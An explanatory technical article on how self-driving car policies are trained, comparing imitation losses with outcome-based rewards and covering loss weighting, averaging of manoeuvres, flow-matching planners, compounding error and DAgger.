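# How to specify the training objective for a self-driving car: imitating human drivers or rewarding outcomes

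## Why is it hard to say what a self-driving car should optimise?

In a self-driving car, a computer program steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers can write this program by hand, as rules for each situation, but roads produce so many situations that researchers often train it instead. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score. This score is the training objective, and somebody has to choose it. One family of objectives scores the program on how closely it copies an expert driver, usually a person. The other scores it on the outcomes of its driving, such as whether the car reaches its destination and whether it hits anything on the way.

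Learning to drive by imitation began with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the correct curvature, and had only planned to train it on a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* later reported that the network could learn from a human driver's responses in under five minutes.

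### Why a drive has no final score

In some tasks, the rules define the objective, as in Go, where every game ends in a win or a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained its AlphaZero program by having it play against itself and scoring only the final position: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw, which chess and shogi allow. The score didn't depend on how elegantly the program won, because that doesn't matter in Go. Starting from random play and given only the rules, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

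No single result shows how good a drive was. A car can reach its destination without hitting anything and still arrive forty minutes late, frighten its passenger, run a red light or force a bus to brake hard. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, call driving a multiattribute problem because many separate things affect how good a drive is. A designer has to identify them, measure them and combine them into a single number. Traffic law doesn't supply that number, since a drive can be perfectly legal and still be very late or frightening for the passenger.

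Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, define about the simplest score a drive could have. The score $r(\Omega)$ is 1 if the drive has no crash and 0 if it has one, where $\Omega$ stands for everything that happens from start to finish.

A car that never leaves its parking space never crashes, so it always gets the highest possible score, 1, while any car driving in traffic has some chance of crashing and scoring lower.

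If someone optimised this formula directly, standing still would be a perfect solution and an easy one to find. Zhang and Cho do not discuss this problem, but their method avoids it because they train their program to copy a rule-based driver that moves around a racing simulator. They use the formula only to state the result they hope for.

Knox and colleagues test rewards by comparing three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the successful drive first, staying parked second and the crash last. The no-crash reward correctly scores the crash lowest, but it scores the other two equally because it leaves out the purpose of driving, which is to get somewhere. Giving the reward only at the end also makes learning harder, since it leaves unclear which of the many actions along the way earned the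 result. AlphaZero still learned from rewards given only at the end of each game, but those rewards covered everything it was meant to achieve.

"No crash" is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the behaviour someone actually wants. A proxy often works well until it is optimised. Among commuters, a clean accident record is a fair sign of a good driver, because they all have to get to work. A training procedure has no such constraint, so it may produce a car that avoids crashes by staying parked. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also point out that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. A better learning algorithm would therefore not fix the no-crash reward, and the car would just learn to stay parked after less training.

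### One scene and the vocabulary

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist riding at 12 mph on a road with one lane in each direction and a 30 mph limit. The driver may pass or follow, and either can be right. Under *Using the road (159 to 203)* in the Highway Code, the British guidance for drivers, someone overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph should leave at least 1.5 metres, and should wait behind if that is impossible. Drivers should not overtake on the approach to a bend or the brow of a hill, or wherever they have any doubt, but they should also avoid holding up a long queue. Road markings can also restrict passing. Where the road has double white lines and the nearer one is solid, *Lines and lane markings on the road* allows a driver to cross it to pass a cyclist only if the road is clear and the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less, so the driver could not cross it to pass this cyclist.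 Researchers call each distinct reasonable manoeuvre in a scene a *mode*. Without the solid line, this scene has at least two modes, passing and following.

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, including where the car is, how fast it is going, where the cyclist is, and whether a van is coming the other way. A car rarely has access to all of this; a bend in the road may hide the van, for example. The car has only an *observation*, such as the current image from a front-facing camera. In many formulas, $s$ stands for both the state and the observation.

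An *action* is what the car does at one instant. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), an action consists of throttle and brake values between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1, all updated 20 times a second. The *policy*, usually written $\pi_\theta$, is the function that maps what the car observes to what it does. Training adjusts its parameters, $\theta$. Some policies output *waypoints*, which are future positions of the car, instead of pedal and steering values, and a separate controller works out how to follow them. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over a whole drive, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$

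A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert performing the task. The expert is usually a human driver, but not always: the policy that Kieto released learned from about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot built into CARLA, a driving simulator. A *loss* is a number that training pushes down, and an *imitation loss* grows with the difference between the policy's output and the expert's recorded action or path. A *reward* is a number that the designer's formula assigns to each step of driving. Training pushes rewards up, or more exactly it pushes up their sum over a drive, the *return*. (Zhang and Cho's 1 or 0 covers a whole drive, so in these terms it is really a return, although they call it a reward.)

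### The two objectives in symbols

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence of Expert*, set the two objectives side by side. In slightly simplified notation, the imitation objective is

$$
\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}} \big[\, \ell(\pi_\theta(s),\, a) \,\big].
$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $a$ is what the expert did in state $s$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The objective is to make the average difference between the policy and the expert, over the recorded states, as small as possible. Zhang and Cho use the squared difference. If the expert's steering value was 0.10 and the policy's is 0.07, the loss at that instant is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009. *Behaviour cloning* means training a policy in this way by ordinary supervised learning, and the policy does no driving while it learns.

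The outcome-based objective is

$$
\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) \Big],
$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy itself produces by driving, $T$ is its last step, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$. The average is there because the same policy will meet different traffic on different days, and a manoeuvre that usually succeeds will sometimes fail. Many researchers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that the near future counts for more.

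The imitation objective scores resemblance to an expert, while the outcome-based objective scores consequences. They also score behaviour in different states, as the subscripts under $\mathbb{E}$ show. In the imitation objective, the states come from $\mathcal{D}$, which records the expert's own driving. If the expert never drifted towards the kerb, no part of the score concerns what to do near it. In the outcome-based objective, the states come from $\pi_\theta$, so a policy that drifts towards the kerb receives rewards for what it does there. After training, every policy has to drive in the states it reaches by itself. Kieto stresses this mismatch between imitation training and use, which can lead to *compounding error*, in which small mistakes take the car into unfamiliar situations where it makes larger ones.

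Designers can change one of these choices without the other. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a small planner that learns by imitation while it drives in a simulator. Human driving is still the standard, but the planner learns in situations its own actions have created. Designers can also use both objectives in turn. *CLEAR* (2026) first trains a driving model on about 3.1 million recorded samples, with an imitation loss on its waypoints. The model then drives in simulation for up to 100 million more samples, maximising a discounted return based on how much of its route the car completes.

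Imitation is still the more common choice. *DriveMLP* describes it as the dominant approach to planning because it scales well to large collections of human driving, and Li and colleagues call it the mainstream solution in industry. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that with imitation, nobody has to write a reward by hand and the policy does not have to learn by trial and error in an environment. These practical advantages have little to do with whether copying human drivers is the right objective.

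### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose a demonstration of the cyclist scene shows a driver who follows for eight seconds, until an oncoming van has passed, and then pulls out. A policy receives the recorded images one at a time. At the third second it steers slightly right, which is too early. The scoring program adds the difference from the driver's action, a fraction of a point, to the total and supplies the next recorded image. In that image the car is still behind the cyclist, where the driver kept it. This setup is *open loop*, meaning that the policy's output has no effect on what it receives next.

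In *closed loop*, the policy's steering moves the car, in a simulator or on a real road. The next image comes from a position slightly further to the right, with the van a little closer, and the policy has to choose its next action from there. At 20 decisions a second, it makes 1,200 decisions in a one-minute drive. Open-loop scoring compares each of these separately with what the driver did in the recording. In closed loop, each decision affects the situations that follow, and the recording soon stops being a usable reference because it doesn't show what the driver would have done with the car half a metre over the centre line.

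Both terms apply to training as well as testing. Behaviour cloning is open-loop training, while the outcome-based objective above requires closed-loop driving because the policy has to generate the trajectories. Closed-loop simulators differ in whether other vehicles react to the car. Li and colleagues test their planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving, which has one open-loop setting and two closed-loop ones. In the non-reactive closed-loop setting, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so if the policy pulls out in front of the van, the van keeps coming. In the reactive setting, a simple traffic model drives the other vehicles. The *DriveMLP* planner was trained in a non-reactive simulator, so even closed-loop training may leave out other people's reactions.

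### Passing or following the cyclist

Under the imitation objective, the correct output at the third second is to follow the bicycle, because the recorded driver did. The loss has no term for the van. A policy that responds to the van could score the same on this recording as one that has only learned to wait about eight seconds behind any bicycle, though the two would behave very differently on an otherwise empty road.

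The loss doesn't measure distance to the cyclist either. Suppose the driver passed with 1.6 metres to spare, and two policies plan paths that differ from the driver's by 20 centimetres, one towards the cyclist and one away. A squared difference gives both the same loss, although the first leaves 1.4 metres, which is less than the Highway Code recommends, and the second leaves 1.8. If the driver had passed at 80 centimetres, a policy that did exactly the same would have a loss of zero. Imitation still has a considerable advantage, because nobody has to write down anything about clearances, vans or sight lines. If the people in the recordings mostly give cyclists room, a policy that copies them well mostly will too.

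With the outcome-based objective, what the car learns depends on the reward. The no-crash version gives 1 for following the cyclist all the way to town, 1 for a careful overtake, 1 for an overtake that brushes the cyclist's sleeve (if that doesn't count as a crash), and 1 for pulling over and switching off the engine. An obvious fix is to reward progress as well. Suppose the car earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points for a collision. These numbers are invented, but a designer has to do this kind of arithmetic. In 20 seconds the car covers about 107 metres at the cyclist's 12 mph, or about 268 at 30 mph. If $p$ is the chance of hitting the cyclist during the overtake, and we ignore the metres lost after a collision, passing has an expected return of $268 - 1000p$, against 107 for following. Passing therefore has the higher return whenever $p$ is below about 0.16, so a policy that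 maximised this return would accept nearly a one-in-six chance of hitting the cyclist to save a few seconds.

Raising the penalty to a million points lowers the threshold to about one in 6,200. Whether that is strict enough depends on how much danger a cyclist should bear for a driver's convenience, which can't be worked out from the optimiser. Even with the larger penalty, the sum still leaves out clearance, the cyclist's fright and the length of the queue behind. A pass at ten centimetres that happens to miss therefore earns the same 268 points as a pass at two metres, until somebody decides how many points the difference is worth.

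## What does an imitation loss measure when the output is steering, throttle and brake?

Copying human drivers spares a designer from deciding how many points a near miss should cost. The designer still has to set some prices, because a driving policy has several outputs and the loss has to be a single number. With squared errors, the loss at one instant is usually a weighted sum:

$$
\ell = w_s(\hat s - s)^2 + w_g(\hat g - g)^2 + w_b(\hat b - b)^2 .
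$$

Here $s$, $g$ and $b$ are the expert's steering, throttle and brake values, the hats mark the policy's values, and the designer chooses the three weights. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) used a shorter loss with two outputs, steering and acceleration. Braking was negative acceleration, and a single weight set how much an acceleration error counted relative to a steering error.

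### What the weights decide

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) uses absolute errors instead of squared ones in its driving experiments, with weights of 0.5 for steering, 0.45 for throttle and 0.05 for brake. Suppose the expert brakes as hard as possible and the policy doesn't brake at all, with both off the throttle. The brake error is 1, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.05 to the loss. A steering error of 0.1, a twentieth of the steering range, adds the same amount. This weighting may do little harm on average, since drivers spend most of their time off the brake, but few people would consider the two errors equally dangerous.

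The choice of units also weights the outputs. A one-degree steering error is about 0.017 radians, so switching from degrees to radians divides the squared steering error by about 3,300 without changing the brake term. Designers can remove the units by dividing each output by how much it varies in the recordings, but errors then count for more in outputs that vary little. The same steering error therefore adds more to the loss when the recordings come from motorways, where the wheel barely moves, than when they come from car parks.

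The weights can also be learned during training. *Multi-Task Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation at Crowded Intersections* (2022) describes a network with one branch for sideways control and another for speed, which learns an uncertainty for each and uses it to adjust the weights. In the usual form of this method, an output that is hard to predict gets less weight. This stops noise from dominating training, but a hard-to-predict output can still matter a great deal, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb. Fixed weights are also still used. *VITAL* (2026) describes a planner that represents a path by two groups of numbers and gives them relative weights of 1 and 2.

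### The same steering error at two speeds

None of these weights depends on how fast the car is going. To see why that matters, engineers' "bicycle model" is enough; it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. If the front wheel is at a small angle $\delta$ (in radians) and the axles are a distance $L$ apart, the car follows a curve of curvature $\kappa \approx \delta/L$. At speed $v$ its heading changes by $v\kappa$ radians per second, so after $t$ seconds it has moved sideways by about

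$$
y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\, v^2 t^2 = \frac{\delta\, v^2 t^2}{2L}.
$$

If the policy gets the angle of the road wheels wrong by one degree (0.0175 radians) for one second, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase ends up 0.31 metres to one side at 10 m/s (about 22 mph) and 2.8 metres to one side at 30 m/s (about 67 mph). The larger error is enough to carry the car from the middle of a motorway lane into the next one, though real tyres slip, so many cars would move less than this at the higher speed. The steering loss is the same in both cases. To make the loss proportional to the square of the sideways movement, the steering weight would have to grow with the fourth power of speed, making it 81 times as large at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s.

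Some current models still use an imitation loss that doesn't weight steering errors by speed. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes a short reason for its next decision and then plans about six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. A one-degree wheel error is a curvature error of about 0.0062 per metre at any speed. The model's motion equations multiply curvature by speed to get the change in heading only when they convert the output into a path, which happens outside the imitation loss. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained for comma.ai's driver-assistance system that also outputs a desired curvature and acceleration. This policy learns to predict its future positions as well, so speed does affect that part of its loss.

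### Averaging two good manoeuvres

A loss can also go wrong when every driver in the recordings did well. Suppose a broken-down car blocks the middle of a wide road. Half the drivers steer +0.3 and pass on the right, and half steer −0.3 and pass on the left. The policy receives the same image each time, so it has to output one value, $a$, for all of them. Its average squared error is

$$
\tfrac12 (a-0.3)^2 + \tfrac12 (a+0.3)^2 = a^2 + 0.09 .
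$$

This loss is smallest at $a = 0$, which steers straight into the broken-down car. The loss there is 0.09, while a policy that always passed safely on the right would have a loss of 0.18. More generally, the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of what the experts did. If 60% of them had gone right, the mean would be 0.06, which would still cause a collision. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of planners trained by regression, where the loss is the distance between one predicted path and one recorded path.

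With absolute error, the average loss is $\tfrac12|a-0.3| + \tfrac12|a+0.3|$, which equals 0.3 for every $a$ between −0.3 and 0.3. Passing on either side and hitting the car all have the same loss. If 60% of the drivers go right, the lowest loss is at +0.3, because the median minimizes absolute error, whereas squared error would still average the two sides. But suppose 40% of drivers pass on the left, 40% pass on the right, and 20% keep straight and brake to a stop. The median steering value is 0, because the drivers who stop are in the middle, and the median brake value is also 0, because most drivers don't brake. The loss adds separate errors for steering and brake, so its minimum combines the two medians. The resulting policy drives straight at the car without braking, which none of the drivers did.

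Codevilla and colleagues quote Pomerleau's early observation that his network might output two very different directions at a fork, often causing "an oscillation in the dictated travel direction". They also point out that the steering network NVIDIA published in 2016 only followed lanes and roads, so the human driver took over for lane changes and turns. Their solution was to give the policy a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", during both training and driving. This removes the ambiguity about the route, but a navigation system has no command for which side of a broken-down car to pass.

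Averaging can sometimes help. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) used a simulated expert that chose between four target speeds, 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h. A network trained to predict the expert's future positions, with absolute error as the loss, produced speeds across the whole range. Some intermediate speeds are expected because a braking car passes through them, but the network also slowed down when its prediction was uncertain, for example when a cyclist might cut in. Jaeger and colleagues then had the network predict its path and speed separately. When the car used the most likely of the expert's speeds, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre, but using the probability-weighted average speed reduced them to 0.83. Slowing down is often a reasonable compromise between stopping and going, whereas averaging a left and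 a right turn around a broken-down car would steer into it.

### Outputs that keep the manoeuvres apart

A policy doesn't have to output a single value. In a *mixture density*, it outputs several bell curves, each with a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density they give to the expert's action:

$$
\ell = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2).
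$$

For the broken-down car, two equally weighted curves centred on +0.3 and −0.3, each 0.05 wide, have a loss of about −1.38. (The loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) The best single curve, centred on 0 and 0.3 wide, has a loss of about 0.21, so training now favours the two real manoeuvres. The car must then choose between them, for example by taking the centre of the curve with the largest weight, because averaging the curves would give 0 again.

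Goff and colleagues use a related method, in which the policy predicts five possible trajectories. Each has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve. The loss is $|y-\mu|/b + \log 2b$, where $y$ is the recorded value, $\mu$ is the predicted value and $b$ is a spread that the network also predicts. Where drivers vary a lot, the network can reduce the first term by predicting a larger spread. The logarithm increases with $b$, which discourages large spreads where errors are small.

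Another solution is to cut the range of each output into bins and treat the bins like words in a language model. The policy gives each bin, or *token*, a probability, and the *cross-entropy* loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the bin the expert used. For a whole plan it is

$$
\ell = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, o),
$$

where $o$ is the observation. At the broken-down car, the best policy puts half its probability on the +0.3 bin and half on the −0.3 bin, with a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and nothing on straight ahead. The later tokens depend on the earlier ones, so a plan that begins on the left can continue on the left. In exchange, the loss ignores distance. A policy that is nearly certain of the bin next to the right one can have the same loss as a policy that is nearly certain of the bin at the far end of the range.

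NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 in this way, with 128 tokens per trajectory (one for each acceleration and each curvature value), but producing 128 tokens one after another is slow. On the road, a separate part of the network produces the whole plan by *flow matching*, a close relative of the diffusion models that generate images. In training, the expert's plan $a$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $z_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$, where $t$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network $v_\theta$ learns the direction from the noise to the plan. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives that direction for Alpamayo as $a - \epsilon$, with $a$ rescaled beforehand, and the usual loss is

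$$
\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, o) - (a - \epsilon) \big\rVert^2 .
$$

To drive, the policy draws some noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps, ten of them by default in Alpamayo-R1.

This is a squared error again, so the network still learns an average, but the average covers fewer possibilities as the noise clears. Nearly every starting point therefore ends at one manoeuvre or the other, and the car avoids the obstacle between them. Suppose rescaling turns the two steering values into +1 and −1. At $t=0$, $z_t$ is pure noise and carries no information about which way the driver went, so the best predicted direction points at the middle. At $t=0.5$, a value of $z_t = 0.5$ could have come from +1 with noise of 0 or from −1 with noise of 2. Noise of 0 is about seven times as likely, so the best direction now points mostly towards +1. By $t=0.8$,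 the same value would need noise of −1.5 or 6.5, and the odds in favour of +1 are hundreds of millions to one.

The small steps are essential because a policy that covered the whole distance in one step would use only the direction at $t=0$ and land on the mean. Fast planning matters in a car, so several recent planners still use one step. *MeanFuser* (2026) and *Latent-WAM++* (2026) describe planners that learn the average direction over the whole journey, so that one step can land where many small ones would. Both also draw the starting noise from several bell curves to get a variety of plans. The *VITAL* planner also takes one step, but its training combines ordinary flow matching with a second loss on the finished path. By the arithmetic above, the flow-matching loss alone would lead a perfectly trained network to the average manoeuvre.

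Diffusion and flow planners can produce varied plans. *LAP* (2025) shows one proposing a wide range of speeds and turning radii for the same right turn. But each recorded scene contains only one path, so the network can learn other manoeuvres only from similar scenes, and some planners end up proposing only paths close to the recorded one. Plans can also change from moment to moment. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) compares flow-matching and token outputs on the same underlying network, and in its examples the flow-matching plans jump between adjacent frames while the token plans are much steadier. Fresh noise at every frame is a likely cause, since it could make the planner choose to pass in one frame and wait in the next. Neither kind of output is better in every respect. The choice also affects how fast small errors grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz,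 Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) found that errors grew more with squared-error cloning than with a diffusion policy in a simulated control task.

### Choosing from a set of paths

A planner can also choose from a list of paths. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,192 four-second paths, made by clustering 700,000 recorded ones. The simplest imitation loss for such a list is cross-entropy again, $-\log p_{i^*}$, where $i^*$ is the listed path closest to the driver's. Because the planner can only choose listed paths, it can't output an unlisted average of two paths, but it also can't choose a good path that isn't on the list.

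Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, generate new candidates for each scene instead. Their loss compares every candidate $\tau_i$ with the human path $\hat\tau$ and counts only the closest:

$$
\ell = \min_i \lVert \tau_i - \hat\tau \rVert_1 .
$$

If one candidate passes the broken-down car on the left and another passes on the right, the loss can be zero whichever way the driver went. The candidates that don't match the driver's path get no training from that recording. In *FlowR2A*, Li and colleagues object to this kind of loss because it leaves many candidates poor or degenerate.

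The minimum also doesn't determine which candidate to drive. Kirby and colleagues add a second network, trained with cross-entropy, that predicts how each candidate will do on rule-based checks of collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The car takes the path with the highest combined score. The planner therefore learns from outcomes as well as imitation, but combining the scores requires weights again. Kirby and colleagues set them all to 1 in training and let users change them afterwards, for example to favour comfort over progress. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines an imitation score with rule-based scores and chooses the weights by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best.

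*Driving on Memory* (2026) tests two versions of the Kirby planner without a camera. The scoring network often picked a path that kept the car stationary, much as the no-crash reward favours a parked car. Almost any movement might end in a collision when the planner can't see. Selecting paths by predicted progress alone raised the driving score from 0.5 to 11.6 in one version and from 26.6 to 34.7 in the other. The same change didn't help the version with cameras, so which scoring weights work depends on how well the planner can perceive the scene.

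### Controls or waypoints

The candidate paths above are made of waypoints, while the first formula in this section compared pedals and steering. Either fits the imitation objective, as *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) points out, but they weight errors differently. If the loss compares the car's position after one second, the one-degree steering error produces a distance of 0.31 metres at 10 m/s and 2.8 metres at 30 m/s. Squared, these are about 0.10 and 7.9, so the factor of 81 between the two speeds arises without anyone choosing it. An early error in heading also shifts every later waypoint, so the loss counts it many times. The path generator in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) instead learns the differences between successive waypoints, so an error in one difference counts only once.

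The controller typically computes a target speed from the spacing between waypoints and a steering angle from their direction. When the car is stopped, all the waypoints are in the same place and have no direction. Jaeger and colleagues note that the steering signal is then undefined and the controller needs an extra rule. The waypoint loss can still be zero, because the expert's waypoints are all in that same place.

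Small errors in position can also translate into large accelerations. Suppose waypoints are a tenth of a second apart and each is off by a random 2 centimetres. The squared error is only 0.0004 square metres. But acceleration is the difference between successive changes in position, divided by the time step squared, so these errors produce random accelerations of about 5 m/s², comparable to hard braking. Following the waypoints exactly would shake the passengers, so controllers usually smooth them.

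With Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA found that training on raw positions was sensitive to sensor noise. Training on acceleration and curvature gave better closed-loop driving, even though a loss on curvature, unlike a loss on positions, doesn't automatically account for speed. NVIDIA fitted smooth controls to the recorded paths to get the targets, so the model learns a smoothed version of what the driver did. Waypoints can also describe a path that no car could follow. *FeaXDrive* (2026) reports that a diffusion planner trained without a curvature term broke the curvature limit at a rate of 7.51%.

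The loss on a recorded path measures the plan but not the controller. In AlpaSim, the simulator that NVIDIA released alongside Alpamayo, the driving model and the controller run as separate programs, and a closed-loop test measures the two together. Goff and colleagues simulate delayed steering and wind, which can make a real car deviate from a good plan. If a passenger complains that the car brakes too sharply, the cause could be the planner or the controller, even if the waypoint loss is low.

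## Why can small copying errors end in a crash?

A policy can have a low imitation loss on every recorded drive and still leave the road as its small errors compound. Careful drivers correct small drifts early, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back from the edge of the lane.

### Why the bound grows with the square of the drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and each step has a penalty of 1 if the car is in trouble, for example off the road, and 0 otherwise. The expert's total penalty is zero. Let $e$ be the policy's error rate, the average share of steps at which it chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits.

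Until its first mistake, the policy takes the same actions as the expert and reaches the same states, so $e$ describes it correctly. The chance of at least one mistake during the drive is therefore at most $eT$. After a mistake, the car may be in a state that no expert visited. Nobody has measured the error rate there, so the proof assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most $T$ of these, so

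$$
\text{extra cost} \;\le\; eT \times T = eT^2 .
$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 600$ (60 seconds at ten steps a second), the bound is 0.001 × 600² = 360 extra bad steps, or up to 36 seconds of a one-minute drive. If errors didn't compound, each mistake would cause one bad step, after which the car would be back where the expert would have been, and the total would be only 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 extra bad steps. Halving the length of the drive cuts the bound to a quarter but only halves the total without compounding.

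The 360 is an upper limit, and a real policy's expected cost may be far below it. Since $e$ is an average, the limit has to cover a policy with a 60% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. If the chance is 0.001 at every step instead, the expected cost is about 149, even if the car never recovers. Cars usually can recover, and if the policy always gets back on track within two seconds, or 20 steps, the expected cost is at most about 12. These policies all have the same error rate on the recordings, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell which of them is safe to put in a car. A cleverer proof can't give a better general bound, because the cost can grow this fast even in a problem with only three states, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

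### Asking the expert about the policy's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, perhaps with some help from the expert, and record the states it reaches.
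3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) defines the driver in round $i$ as a mixture, $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi_i$ is the current policy and $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of the driving. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) states that the expert's average share has to approach zero over many rounds. Otherwise the data would keep coming from drives in which the expert was helping.

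In DAgger, if the policy drifts 40 centimetres towards the kerb, the expert labels steering away from the kerb as the correct action, and the next policy trains on that example. The training is still supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data.

How much this helps depends on how easily the expert could repair a mistake. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, $\mu$, as the most bad steps that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy then adds at most $\mu e T$ bad steps on average, where $e$ is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. With the earlier numbers, this bound is 0.6 if $\mu$ is 1 and 12 if $\mu$ is 20. For a small drift within a lane, $\mu$ is small. If the policy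 pulls out in front of a lorry, even an excellent driver may be unable to prevent the crash, and $\mu$ can be as large as $T$, so the bound again grows with $T^2$.

The guarantee also requires a *no-regret* training method, meaning one in which the policy's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The guarantee is of little use unless that best policy has a low loss on the collected data.

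DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. At ten steps a second, each minute of driving produces 600 states to label. A person would have to judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond, while a partly trained policy drove. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell avoided the danger of letting such a policy drive a real car by using a human expert in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, also point out that such methods ignore how bad the consequences of each action are. A disagreement with the expert on an empty road therefore counts as much as the same disagreement beside a cyclist.

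### Why longer drives may not need more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues showed that copying recordings can do much better than the square suggests if the policy trains with *log-loss*, such as the cross-entropy loss on action tokens. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},
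$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated drives, $R$ is the most that a whole drive can cost, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the drive doesn't appear. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, longer drives need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step can cost 1, then $R = T$, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of its square.

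In the proof, let $\rho$ be the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a drive. They reach the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is driving. A drive has no extra cost if they never disagree and at most $R$ if they do, so the extra cost is at most $R\rho$. In the one-minute example, $\rho$ is at most 0.6 and $R$ is 600, so the bound is again 360.

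With log-loss, $\rho$ falls faster as demonstrations are added. The log-losses over a drive add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions, so a longer demonstration gives training more evidence against a policy that goes wrong somewhere. Counting mistakes doesn't use this evidence. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

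Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, DAgger included, can improve on linear growth for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger can still be useful, because the main results assume that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, whereas a human driver may use mirrors, sounds and memories that a camera-based policy lacks. Human drivers also vary. When the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the drive's length, if every step can add to the total penalty. Foster and colleagues think that interactive training probably has real benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain.

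### How a continuous action can make errors explode

These bounds count each action as right or wrong, which makes little sense for steering. If the expert steers 0.0700 and the policy steers 0.0701, the policy counts as wrong. It will then be wrong at nearly every step, so $e$ is about 1 and the bounds are useless. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the size of each error instead, and their result is much more pessimistic.

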